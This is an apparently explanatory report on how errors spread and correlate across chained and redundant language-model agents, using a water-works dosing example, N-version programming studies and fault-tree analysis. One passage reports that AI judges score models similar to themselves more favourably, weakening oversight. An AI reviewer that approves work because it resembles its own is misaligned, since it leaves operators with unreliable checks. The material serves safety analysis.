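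REPA did much less well at predicting sizes. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. Across ten further sets of questions, the ranking was usually good, but the accuracy of the sizes varied widely. The average error was 0.02 for questions about DNA and 0.39 for questions about photosynthesis, although the rank correlation was above 0.8 for both. An analyst could use the method to decide which of two workflows is more sensitive to a bad sensor, but not to predict how far the setpoint would move.

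The scoring is another weak point. In the runs behind these correlations, the observer received a description of the planted error, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence. It scored both the changes used to make the prediction and those the prediction had to match, so some of the agreement may come from how the observer tends to score. Direct regression used the same scores, so the gap between 0.84 and 0.47 is more trustworthy than the 0.84.

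REPA predicts how much the output changes once an error is present. Even if that prediction were perfect, calculating a probability of failure would also require the frequency of such errors and the chance that the changed output is wrong in a way that matters. At the water works, a sensor error that changes half the words of a plan but leaves the setpoint at 1.0 mg/L is harmless, while an error that changes only the setpoint, from 1.0 to 2.0 mg/L, may be harmful.

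The same measurements can help find where a fault began. An agent that receives bad input often shows a larger decline than the agent that caused the fault. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent and, for each agent, subtracted the part of its decline that its predecessors explained. This identified the disabled agent in 77 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent when they picked the agent with the largest change. But they always disabled the first agent in the workflow, which has no predecessors to confuse the diagnosis, so a fault in the middle could be harder to find.

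### When a chain has loops

In a loop, an agent's mistake can come back to it from another agent and seem to be confirmed. Suppose model C returns a rejected plan to model B with comments for revision. If C's comments repeat B's false assumption that the night will be busy, B may be more likely to keep that assumption.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe such exchanges with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. It follows one false claim through a network of agents in rounds. An agent adopts the claim when its output asserts it or depends on it. Quoting the claim in order to reject it does not count. Two rates govern the process:

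- The adoption rate β is the probability that an agent adopts the claim in a given round from one other agent that it reads and that already holds the claim.
- The recovery rate δ is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round.

If s is the probability that an agent holds the claim now, then the probability in the next round is

(1 − δ)s + (1 − s) × (probability that at least one source passes it on).

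With β = 0.3, an agent that reads the output of one agent holding the claim adopts it with probability 0.3. If it reads the output of two, the probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. This assumes the two attempts are independent, and the probability may be lower or higher if both agents repeat the same sentence from the same document.

While the claim is still rare, the equation simplifies, and its growth depends on the pattern of who reads whom. Write the pattern as a matrix, with a 1 wherever the agent in the row reads the agent in the column and a 0 elsewhere. The spectral radius of this matrix, written ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It gives the factor by which the number of routes through the network grows with each additional round, in the long run. For two agents that read each other, ρ is 1. For three that all read one another it is 2, and for five it is 4. The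 share of agents holding the claim then changes in each round by a factor of about

(1 − δ) + βρ,

which is greater than 1 when βρ > δ.

If models B and C exchange comments, with β = 0.3 and δ = 0.4, the factor is 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.9 and a false claim tends to die out. If the operator lets model A join, so that all three read one another, the factor becomes 0.6 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.2 and the claim tends to spread. The change comes only from the added connections, since no model has become less reliable.

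#### Why the threshold does not apply to a single pass

In a chain without loops, influence moves one component forward each round and stops after the last one. No route returns to where it started, so every eigenvalue is zero, and so is ρ. The growth condition becomes 0 > δ, which is never true. An error can still spread along a one-way chain, so the threshold is not a general test of safety.

The experiment in the same paper shows otherwise. Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each layout. In the one-way chain, the spectral radius was zero, yet the codeword reached 92 per cent of the agents. The best-fitting adoption rate for that chain was 0.92 and the recovery rate 0.005. When all five agents read one another, the spectral radius was 4, but the codeword reached only slightly more of them,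 98 per cent.

The threshold indicates whether a rare claim will multiply in the long run as agents keep exchanging messages. The operator of a one-way chain needs to know how likely an error is to get from the first agent to the last, which the analyst calculates by multiplying the probabilities along the path. If each of the four links between five agents passes on an error with probability 0.92, then 0.92⁴, or 72 per cent, of errors reach the end in a single pass. REPA handles loops similarly, treating each round as a new set of agents, which turns any finite exchange into a branching one-way chain, and then adding up the paths.

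The codeword experiment supports the equations only weakly. A codeword has no meaning, so agents have no reason to correct it, and the fitted recovery rates were unsurprisingly close to zero. The researchers also adjusted two rates to match only four points on each curve. The fit shows that the equations can describe copying, but an operator who wants to know whether agents drop a false forecast has to measure δ with false forecasts.

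### Chains that reduce errors

In the formula without repair, longer chains always produce more errors. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Hallucination Cascade*. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten subjects from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split every answer into individual claims and scored each one.

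| Chain | Hallucination score, first agent | Hallucination score, last agent | Factual accuracy, first agent | Factual accuracy, last agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.789 | 0.769 |

Both hallucination and accuracy fell, which is possible because the two scores measure different things. The hallucination score is an average over the claims in an answer, based on how poorly reference facts support each claim and on the verdict of a language model acting as judge. Factual accuracy measures how well the claims agree with verified reference facts. For example, if each unsupported claim counts as 1 and each supported one as 0, an answer with ten claims, four of them unsupported, has a hallucination score of 0.4. If the next agent deletes two of the unsupported claims, the score falls to 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, although the agent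 has corrected nothing. If the agent also deletes true claims or makes them vaguer, accuracy can fall at the same time.

Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2 per cent of them and made another 19.4 per cent less wrong. It left 21.3 per cent as they were, made 7.3 per cent worse and deleted 11.4 per cent. In 3.8 per cent of cases it damaged or removed a claim that had been right. Most of the improvement therefore seems to be real. The 35.2 per cent is not quite the same quantity as the repair rate of 0.3 used above, though the values are close, because the total also includes claims that were right to begin with.

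A bigger difficulty is that the agents were different models. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in these chains, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 therefore combines the effects of a later position and a different model. The averages also imply that the second agent in the three-agent chains scored about 0.352, so the score fell by 0.071 at the first handover and by 0.079 at the second. Under the paper's own equation, which has the same form as the repair formula, each fall should be smaller than the last. A change of model at each step explains the pattern better than constant rates do.

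The same study also varied the order of the models. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 for hallucination, compared with 0.417 for a single agent, and had almost the same accuracy as the single agent, about 0.79. Chains that ended with LLaMA-3-70B scored 0.263 and 0.271, with an accuracy of about 0.77. Reviewing therefore reduced hallucination even when the last model was the one most prone to it. But much of the headline improvement, and most of the lost accuracy, came with the choice of the last model. A single model with access to retrieved documents had the highest accuracy, 0.815, which suggests that a source of facts can help more than another reviewer.

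These results fit the repair formula better than they first appear to, because a chain that starts with more errors than its balance level should improve as it goes on. The kind of work also matters. All the agents in this study answered the same question and could see it, so each later agent was in effect a reviewer. In the ten-step plan, each step adds new work to the last and may never see the original data. The water works has both kinds of link, since model B builds on the forecast and model C reviews the plan.

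Large models corrected almost nothing in the credit chains, and this difference from the hallucination study probably has similar causes. The credit agents answered yes or no, and every agent in a chain was the same model. In the hallucination study, the agents rewrote long answers and could change any claim, and each agent came from a different developer. Neither study's correction rate can be assumed to apply to a dosing plan without a new measurement.

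### What a 17-fold amplification measures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 configurations of language-model agents on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, all with similar computing budgets. They found that teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, but this figure does not mean that an error grew 17-fold along a chain or that failures increased 17-fold.

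The study defines two measures of amplification. The task-level measure is the share of tasks that a team fails divided by the share that a single agent fails. The trace-level measure uses the text of the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. The table gives both, with the task-level ratios calculated from the average success rates.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Task-level error ratio | Trace-level amplification |
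|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, answers joined at the end | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus direct exchange | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues put the task-level ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates give a ratio of 1.18 for the independent agents and almost exactly 1 for the other teams. On both estimates, the worst arrangement failed somewhat more often than a single agent. It could not have failed 17 times as often, because the single agent already failed on more than half the tasks.

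The independent agents also never read one another's work, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. The 17.2 figure therefore comes from a system with no chain between the agents, and the lack of checking explains its poor results better than an error growing from one agent to the next. The figure also cannot mean 17 times as much total work, because these teams took only 58 per cent more turns than a single agent. In the researchers' statistical model of performance across all 260 configurations, trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own.

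Confusing the two measures would badly distort a hazard analysis. Suppose a single agent writes a wrong dosing plan on 5 per cent of nights and the operator considers replacing it with a team of independent agents. Multiplying that rate by 17.2 gives 86 per cent, while multiplying it by 1.18 gives 5.9 per cent. Even the smaller figure is only a rough guide, because a ratio measured on tasks that agents mostly fail may not hold for a task they mostly get right.

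The results behind these averages also varied widely by task. On financial analysis, where agents could look into separate questions in parallel, a coordinated team failed only 0.57 times as often as a single agent. On a Minecraft planning task, where each move depends on the one before, the coordinated team failed 1.7 times as often as a single agent, and the independent agents failed 1.9 times as often. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses in planning mainly to the overhead of splitting up a short sequence. The agents looked up recipes and checked stocks that a single agent could already see, and their messages used up budget they needed for reasoning. A ten-step dosing plan is more like the planning task than the financial one, so dividing it among more agents could make it worse even if every handover were perfect.

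## Independence and common-cause failure

A second reviewer helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose the water works adds model D, another language model, to check the plans that model C approves. Each model on its own misses 10 per cent of wrong plans.

Two failures are statistically independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. The probability that both happen is then the product of their separate probabilities, so models C and D would both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of wrong plans. If model D instead misses exactly the plans that model C misses, 10 per cent get through, as before. Each model's error rate is the same in both cases, so testing the models separately cannot show which case applies.

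### The beta-factor model

Components have a common-cause failure when they fail together because of something they share. The beta-factor model describes this with one number, β, the fraction of each component's failures that have a shared cause. (It is unrelated to the adoption rate β used for false claims in loops.) If each component fails with probability Q, then

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

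If each of two reviewers misses 10 per cent of wrong plans, and half of those misses have a shared cause, both miss about 5.3 per cent of wrong plans (0.05 + 0.05² = 0.0525). The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. For three reviewers, the second term becomes 0.05³, provided that the shared cause affects all three.

| β | Two reviewers both miss | Three reviewers all miss |
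|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

With β at 0.5, a third reviewer achieves almost nothing, because no number of reviewers can bring the result below βQ.

Shared causes increase joint failures by a larger factor when the components are more reliable. The water works' trip fails on one call in 100. Two such trips would both fail on one call in 10,000 if they were independent, but on about one in 925 if β were 0.1, which is about eleven times as often. For the two reviewers, the same β less than doubles the rate at which both fail.

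### Hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that failures can correlate even without the definite shared cause that the beta-factor model might lead an analyst to look for. They studied N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to one specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter, which can also fail, takes the majority answer.

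Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs such teams might write that fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Taking the average over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Independence predicts only the first term. The variance is zero only when every input is equally hard, which is rarely true of real tasks.

Suppose that 90 per cent of wrong dosing plans are easy to spot and a reviewer misses 5 per cent of them, while the other 10 per cent are subtle and a reviewer misses 55 per cent of them. Each reviewer then misses 10 per cent of wrong plans overall. If two reviewers have nothing in common except the task, both will miss the same wrong plan in 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25 per cent of cases, more than three times the 1 per cent expected if their misses were independent.

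An analyst could fit a β of about 0.27 to that result, but the fitted model would predict that three reviewers all miss the same 2.8 per cent, whereas the correct figure here is 1.7 per cent. Similarly, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation number could describe such failures, because the chance of failing together changes with the input.

They also worked through a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs. All the programs handle 98.98 per cent of the inputs correctly, and at most a tenth of the programs fail on any one input. Voting among five programs reduced failures by a factor of about 100, whereas the reduction would be more than 100,000 if the programs failed independently. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion took seventeen programs, compared with five under independence.

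Voting can also make failure more likely. If 60 per cent of programs fail on some input, a majority vote of three randomly chosen programs fails on it 65 per cent of the time, and a vote of five fails 68 per cent of the time.

### The experiment of 1986

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports John Knight and Nancy Leveson's test of the main assumption behind N-version programming, which was already in use. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, using fifteen mostly geometric conditions. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each program ran on a million random cases, and the researchers compared its output with that of a trusted program.

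Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures were independent, the published failure rates imply about 126 cases with two or more failures. The excess was 100 standard deviations, far beyond the 2.33 needed to reject independence.

Some of the shared faults were mathematical mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others remembered that three points lie on a line when the angle they form is zero, but forgot that this is also true at 180 degrees. Programs from both universities shared faults, so the cause was not a single teacher or course.

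About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may remove individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions. If so, testing lowers each component's failure rate but raises β, the shared fraction of failures. Suppose each reviewer has a 10 per cent miss rate, half of it shared with the other reviewers, and further training removes four-fifths of the unshared half. The miss rate falls to 6 per cent, but β rises from 0.5 to 0.83.

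Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of inaccurate statements about their work. They had claimed only that the method may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it never works.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They paired each of 23 models with three programming languages, making 69 configurations across five agent systems. The models dated from 2025 and the first half of 2026 and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each configuration wrote one program, and 48 of the 69 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the others, twelve never produced the required file,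 five crashed at once and four gave wrong answers.

On a million random cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115.36 expected if their failures were independent.

That ratio of 3.7 understates the dependence, because about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences are chance overlaps with the worst program, which was written in Python. Among the Rust programs alone, 419 cases had coincident failures, against 4.91 expected, and the count among the Pascal programs was also 419, against 2.70 expected.

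The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake will wrongly output that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

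Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote in each.

| | Single programs | Votes of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures in a million cases | 387.44 | 130.99 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting helped even though the failures were far from independent, and the published counts suggest why. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times. If all eighteen contain the circle mistake and it causes 419 failures, it adds 18 ÷ 48 × 419 = 157 failures to the average for single programs. In a random group of three, at least two programs contain the mistake 31 per cent of the time, so it adds 131 failures to the average for votes, which is almost exactly the published average. Most of the remaining failures in the single-program average, about 218, come from the one very bad program, which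 any two sound programs outvote.

In this reconstruction, voting removed nearly all the failures unique to one program but only a sixth of those from the shared mistake. Voting protects an operator from picking the worst program, which the acceptance tests could not identify because all 48 programs had passed them. An operator who knew which 27 programs never failed would do better to use one of those. The study covers only one specification, which has been public for decades and may have been in the models' training data.

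### Voting across twelve models

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test with less favourable results. It used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. The models were mostly small or inexpensive systems from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, and the test excluded the largest systems of the time. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then simulated votes among the rest.

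A single program solved a problem completely 88 per cent of the time, a vote of three programs 90 per cent and a vote of five 91 per cent. The researchers divided each gain by the gain expected if the programs failed independently. A result of 1 means that voting helped as much as it would have with independent failures, and 0 means that it did not help.

| How the three programs differ | Same for all three | At least two kinds |
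|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, and changing the prompt made little difference. An operator who runs model C twice with different instructions should therefore expect little from the second review. But voting among different models still achieved less than half of the possible gain. The most reliable pair of models reached 97 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for the better of the two alone.

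Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary inputs. This is a concern for hazard analysis because a safety review matters most when conditions are unusual.

Counting coincident failures can also miss a shared fault. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but when Nogueira and colleagues read the code, they found that most of the programs had the same flaw. These programs used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values in it were arranged. Two reviewers could likewise misunderstand chlorine dosing in the same way and still fail on different nights in a short test.

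### Correlated errors across language models

When programs fail together, comparing their outputs reveals the failure only if the wrong outputs differ, so the danger is greater when models choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Among the 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent expected by chance. Among the 349 on the other, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. The models were of the same generation as Llama 3.1 and 3.2, from 2024.

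The 60 per cent figure describes which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong. It is not a value of β, which concerns how often both are wrong.

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture made more similar errors, but using a different supplier did not guarantee different errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

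Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for chance agreement. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will often agree merely because both are right. On questions with two possible answers, they agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time even if their errors are independent. The measure therefore takes the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

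similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models agree on 91 per cent of the questions, their similarity is 0.09 ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every answer.

The same study had nine models, again mostly from 2024, judge whether other models' answers were right. Each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51 per cent on the same questions in multiple-choice form and the small Qwen model 41 per cent. If models B and C belong to the same family, a high approval rate may therefore partly reflect their similarity.

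Studies disagree on whether stronger models fail more like other models. Both leaderboard studies found that they do, but the study of contest problems found the opposite. The tasks may explain the difference. Weak programmers share simple mistakes, such as slow algorithms, that strong ones avoid. In a multiple-choice test, the questions that strong models still get wrong may be mainly those with one very tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key. Neither result shows how the strongest models of late 2026 would fail on dosing plans.

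Forecasting models' errors can be highly correlated even when their forecasts are unrelated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, and reported an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so both models' errors contain the same outcome. If two forecasters guess independently and at random around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. The reported correlation therefore does not prove that the models share mistakes, though they may well do so.

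### Choosing models that differ

An operator who wants a reviewer unlike model B needs a way to compare models before deployment. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (September 2026) proposed a method that needs only the models' ordinary writing. It uses a compression program, which saves space by finding repeated patterns. If two texts compress to 1,000 bytes each and 1,400 together, they share many patterns, but if they need 2,000 together, the program can find no shared patterns. The method also subtracts the part of the difference that comes only from which characters a model uses, leaving the part that comes from their order.

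The researchers applied this to 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, and compared the models' wrong answers on ten sets of test questions. Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten. The relationship was weak but consistent, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning. Shared failure, corrected for chance, was 48 per cent lower in the group of pairs whose writing differed most than in the group whose writing differed least.

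Even in the group with the most different models, it stayed above chance. Tieman and Markou also did not test whether choosing such models makes a group more reliable. At the water works, the method could narrow a list of candidates for model D, but the operator would still have to test them on dosing plans.

The best partner for model C is one that catches the wrong plans C tends to miss. Suppose wrong plans come in two equally common kinds. Model C misses 2 per cent of the first kind and 18 per cent of the second, and model D does the reverse, so each misses 10 per cent overall. If their misses are independent within each kind, the two models both miss the same plan in 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.36 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent if their misses were independent overall.

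### What conventional redundancy shares

Redundancy has worked well in hardware because parts wear out separately. A worn bearing in one dosing pump does not wear out the bearing in another. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* compares hardware with software and warns that redundancy does not automatically work as well for software, whose failures come from design faults.

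Hardware can share design faults too. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Two pumps of the same age that draw the same gritty water may also wear out in the same month.

If two controllers run the same program and receive the same input, any bug triggered by that input affects both, so β for such faults is effectively 1. The second controller still protects against a broken circuit board in the first. Two copies of a language model may give different answers because of random sampling, but the low score for votes within one model shows that this helps little.

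A fault in a shared sensor can make two otherwise independent devices fail together. Suppose the water works' controller and trip both read one chlorine sensor, and it sticks at 0.8 mg/L while the setpoint is 1.0 mg/L. The controller keeps increasing the dose because the reading never rises, and the trip never acts because the reading never passes 3.5 mg/L. A second sensor for the trip would remove this cause, though both devices might still depend on one power supply.

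Some conventional systems compare the outputs of two different programs instead of taking a vote. In the Swedish railway system that Knight and Leveson describe, the signals turn red if the two programs disagree, so a mistake gets through only if both programs make it. The water works could similarly keep its previous setpoint whenever models C and D disagree, but this would cause more false alarms. If each model wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good plans, independently of the other, the works would lose almost 10 per cent of them.

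### When a check without learning is more independent

Adding a fixed rule to model C can catch more wrong plans than adding a second language model, even if the rule is a worse check on its own. If model C misses 10 of 100 wrong plans, a second language model with β at 0.5 would miss about five of those ten. A rule that checks only the arithmetic might miss 40 of the 100, but if eight of model C's ten misses are arithmetic errors, the rule catches those eight and leaves only two.

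The rule is useful because its mistakes have different causes from a language model's. A language model may approve a plan because the explanation is fluent or resembles its training data, and neither affects a calculation. On the quiet night, a short program that multiplied the setpoint by the evening flow and divided by the forecast flow would have found the overdose, however convincing model B's reasoning was.

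Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adds an important restriction. A fixed rule or a mathematical proof is independent of a model only for the kinds of error it covers. If all ten of model C's misses come from a misunderstanding of the town's needs, the arithmetic rule catches none of them. The independence can also disappear in other ways:

- **The inputs are the same.** If model A had wrongly forecast a flow of 80 litres a second for the quiet night, the rule would have calculated 2.5 mg/L and accepted the plan. The wrong forecast would have misled both the rule and model C.
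- **The specification is wrong.** A rule that correctly applies a limit copied from the wrong regulation will accept the same plans as a model that follows the same document.
- **A language model wrote the rule.** The circle mistake shows that agents from different companies can put the same error into conventional programs. Human programmers do this too, as the experiment of 1986 found.

A human reviewer is not automatically independent either. Ghanem points out that a reviewer who reads the machine's output before forming a view may repeat its mistake.

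Independence is therefore a property of a pair of components doing a particular task, and an operator can measure it. Ghanem proposes taking the rate at which a reviewer misses a model's own errors and dividing it by the rate at which the reviewer misses errors planted without that model. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. If model C misses 10 per cent of the errors that engineers plant in dosing plans but 30 per cent of the errors that model B makes, the ratio is 3, and assuming independence understates the number of errors that escape review threefold. The planted errors have to be about as difficult to detect as the real ones, or the ratio will partly measure difficulty.

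Such tests work for fairly common failures. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. At one plan a night, the water works would need about 2,700 years to collect a million plans. Butler and Finelli also considered the non-experimental arguments for independence too weak to justify taking it as an axiom.

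## Fault trees for systems with learned components

At the water works, a wrong plan can overdose the water only if it gets past model C, the controller's range check and the trip. How much protection these provide together depends on what they share, and an analyst can use a fault tree to work this out for the whole plant. The tree traces one unwanted event, the top event, back through logical gates to basic events, the causes that the analyst does not break down further.

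### Gates and minimal cut sets

In the NASA manual *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) tell analysts to work backwards from a failure in very small steps. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate cause is either that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it, not that a main has burst in the street. The analyst turns to the pipe behind the tap only if no water is reaching the tap. Larger steps are quicker but can skip a cause.

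Gates state how causes combine. Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey of more than 150 papers, describe the common ones:

- Under an AND gate, the event above happens only if all the events below it happen.
- Under an OR gate, one of the events below is enough.
- Under a voting gate, it takes a given number of them, such as two out of three.

Suppose two dosing pumps, either of which can do the whole job, run on one power supply. Dosing stops if both pumps fail or if the power fails. A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, here the loss of dosing, and it is minimal if every event in it is necessary. The minimal cut sets here are {pump 1 fails, pump 2 fails} and {power fails}. The set {pump 1 fails, power fails} is also a cut set, but it is not minimal because the power failure alone stops dosing.

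To estimate the probability of the top event, the analyst multiplies the probabilities within each minimal cut set and adds up the results. If each pump fails with probability 0.01 and the power with probability 0.001, the total is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011. The multiplication assumes that the basic events are independent. The addition overstates the total because it counts an occasion twice when two cut sets happen together. The error is negligible for rare events but matters for common ones. In an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, ten independent cut sets with a probability of 0.1 each add up to 1, while the true probability is 0.65.

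### The tree for the water works

The top event is that water with more than 4 mg/L of chlorine leaves the plant. Assume that, after the quiet night, the operator moved the trip's sensor close to the dosing point, so a working trip now stops the pump in time. The probabilities are all invented, and each is for one nightly plan.

- **Overdosed water leaves the plant** (AND)
  - The plan is wrong (OR)
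    - Model A's forecast is wrong: 0.02
    - Model B makes a mistake of its own: 0.03
  - Model C misses the mistake: 0.1
  - The setpoint is harmful but within the permitted range: 0.05
  - The trip fails: 0.01

The 0.05 is the probability that a wrong plan, once approved, contains a setpoint that the controller accepts and that overdoses the water that night. Most wrong plans contain no such setpoint. Some specify too little chlorine, a different hazard, and others specify an out-of-range setpoint, which the controller rejects.

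This tree has two minimal cut sets, one for each model that can spoil the plan. The cut set with model A has a probability of 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in a million, and the one with model B has a probability of 1.5 in a million. Together they give 2.5 overdoses per million plans, or about one every 1,100 years.

The 0.1 for model C came from assuming that its misses are independent of the earlier mistakes. If model C shares model B's blind spots and misses 60 per cent of all wrong plans, including those caused by model A's forecasts, the total rises to 15 in a million, or one overdose in about 180 years. If it still catches nine in ten of the plans made wrong by model A's forecasts, the total is 10 in a million.

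#### Adding a shared sensor

Suppose the operator lets model A read the trip's chlorine sensor, so that it can also forecast how much chlorine the water will use up. The controller keeps a sensor of its own. On any given night, the probability that the shared sensor has drifted and reads far too low is 0.001. Model A then overestimates how quickly the water is using up chlorine, and model B raises the setpoint to compensate. Model C checks the plan against the same reading and approves it. The trip does not act, because the reading stays below the trip's limit.

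Ruijters and Stoelinga describe how to add a common cause to a tree. It becomes a new basic event, and an OR gate joins it to the separate failure of every part that it affects. Write A for a wrong forecast, B for a mistake by model B, C for a miss by model C, H for a harmful setpoint within the range, T for a failed trip and S for the drifting sensor. With + for OR and × for AND,

top event = (A + B + S) × (C + S) × H × (T + S).

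The analyst multiplies this out and drops every combination that contains a smaller one, which leaves

top event = A×C×H×T + B×C×H×T + S×H.

| Minimal cut set | Per million plans, C misses 0.1 | Per million plans, C misses 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong, C misses, harmful setpoint, trip fails | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| B wrong, C misses, harmful setpoint, trip fails | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Sensor drifts, harmful setpoint | 50.0 | 50.0 |
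| **Total** | **52.5** | **65.0** |

The shared sensor makes an overdose 21 times as likely, about once in 52 years instead of once in 1,100. Drift is the least likely of the basic events, but it defeats both model C and the trip, so its cut set has two events instead of four. If the controller also read this sensor, as in the earlier stuck-sensor example, drift alone might cause an overdose, and that path could reach 1,000 in a million.

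An analyst who calculated each gate separately and then multiplied the results would wrongly treat one sensor as three independent ones. The gates have probabilities of about 0.050, 0.101 and 0.011. Multiplying these together, and then by 0.05 for the harmful setpoint, gives 2.8 in a million.

#### Which improvement helps most

Importance measures rank the basic events by their effect on the total. The measures that Stamatelatos and colleagues describe include how much the total would fall if an event never happened and how much it would rise if the event were certain to happen. The table gives the resulting totals for the tree with the shared sensor, whose original total is 52.5 in a million.

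| Basic event | Total if it never happened | Total if it were certain |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong | 51.5 | 100 |
| B wrong | 51.0 | 100 |
| C misses | 50.0 | 75 |
| Trip fails | 50.0 | 300 |
| Harmful setpoint within range | 0 | 1,050 |
| Sensor drifts | 2.5 | 50,000 |

Buying better models would be a poor use of money. Even perfect versions of models A and B would leave 50 overdoses in a million plans, whereas a separate sensor for the trip would bring the total down to 3. Narrowing the permitted range of setpoints would also help, because the harmful setpoint belongs to every cut set. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, often only 10 to 20 per cent of the basic events contribute significantly to the probability of the top event.

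#### A published tree that depends on independence

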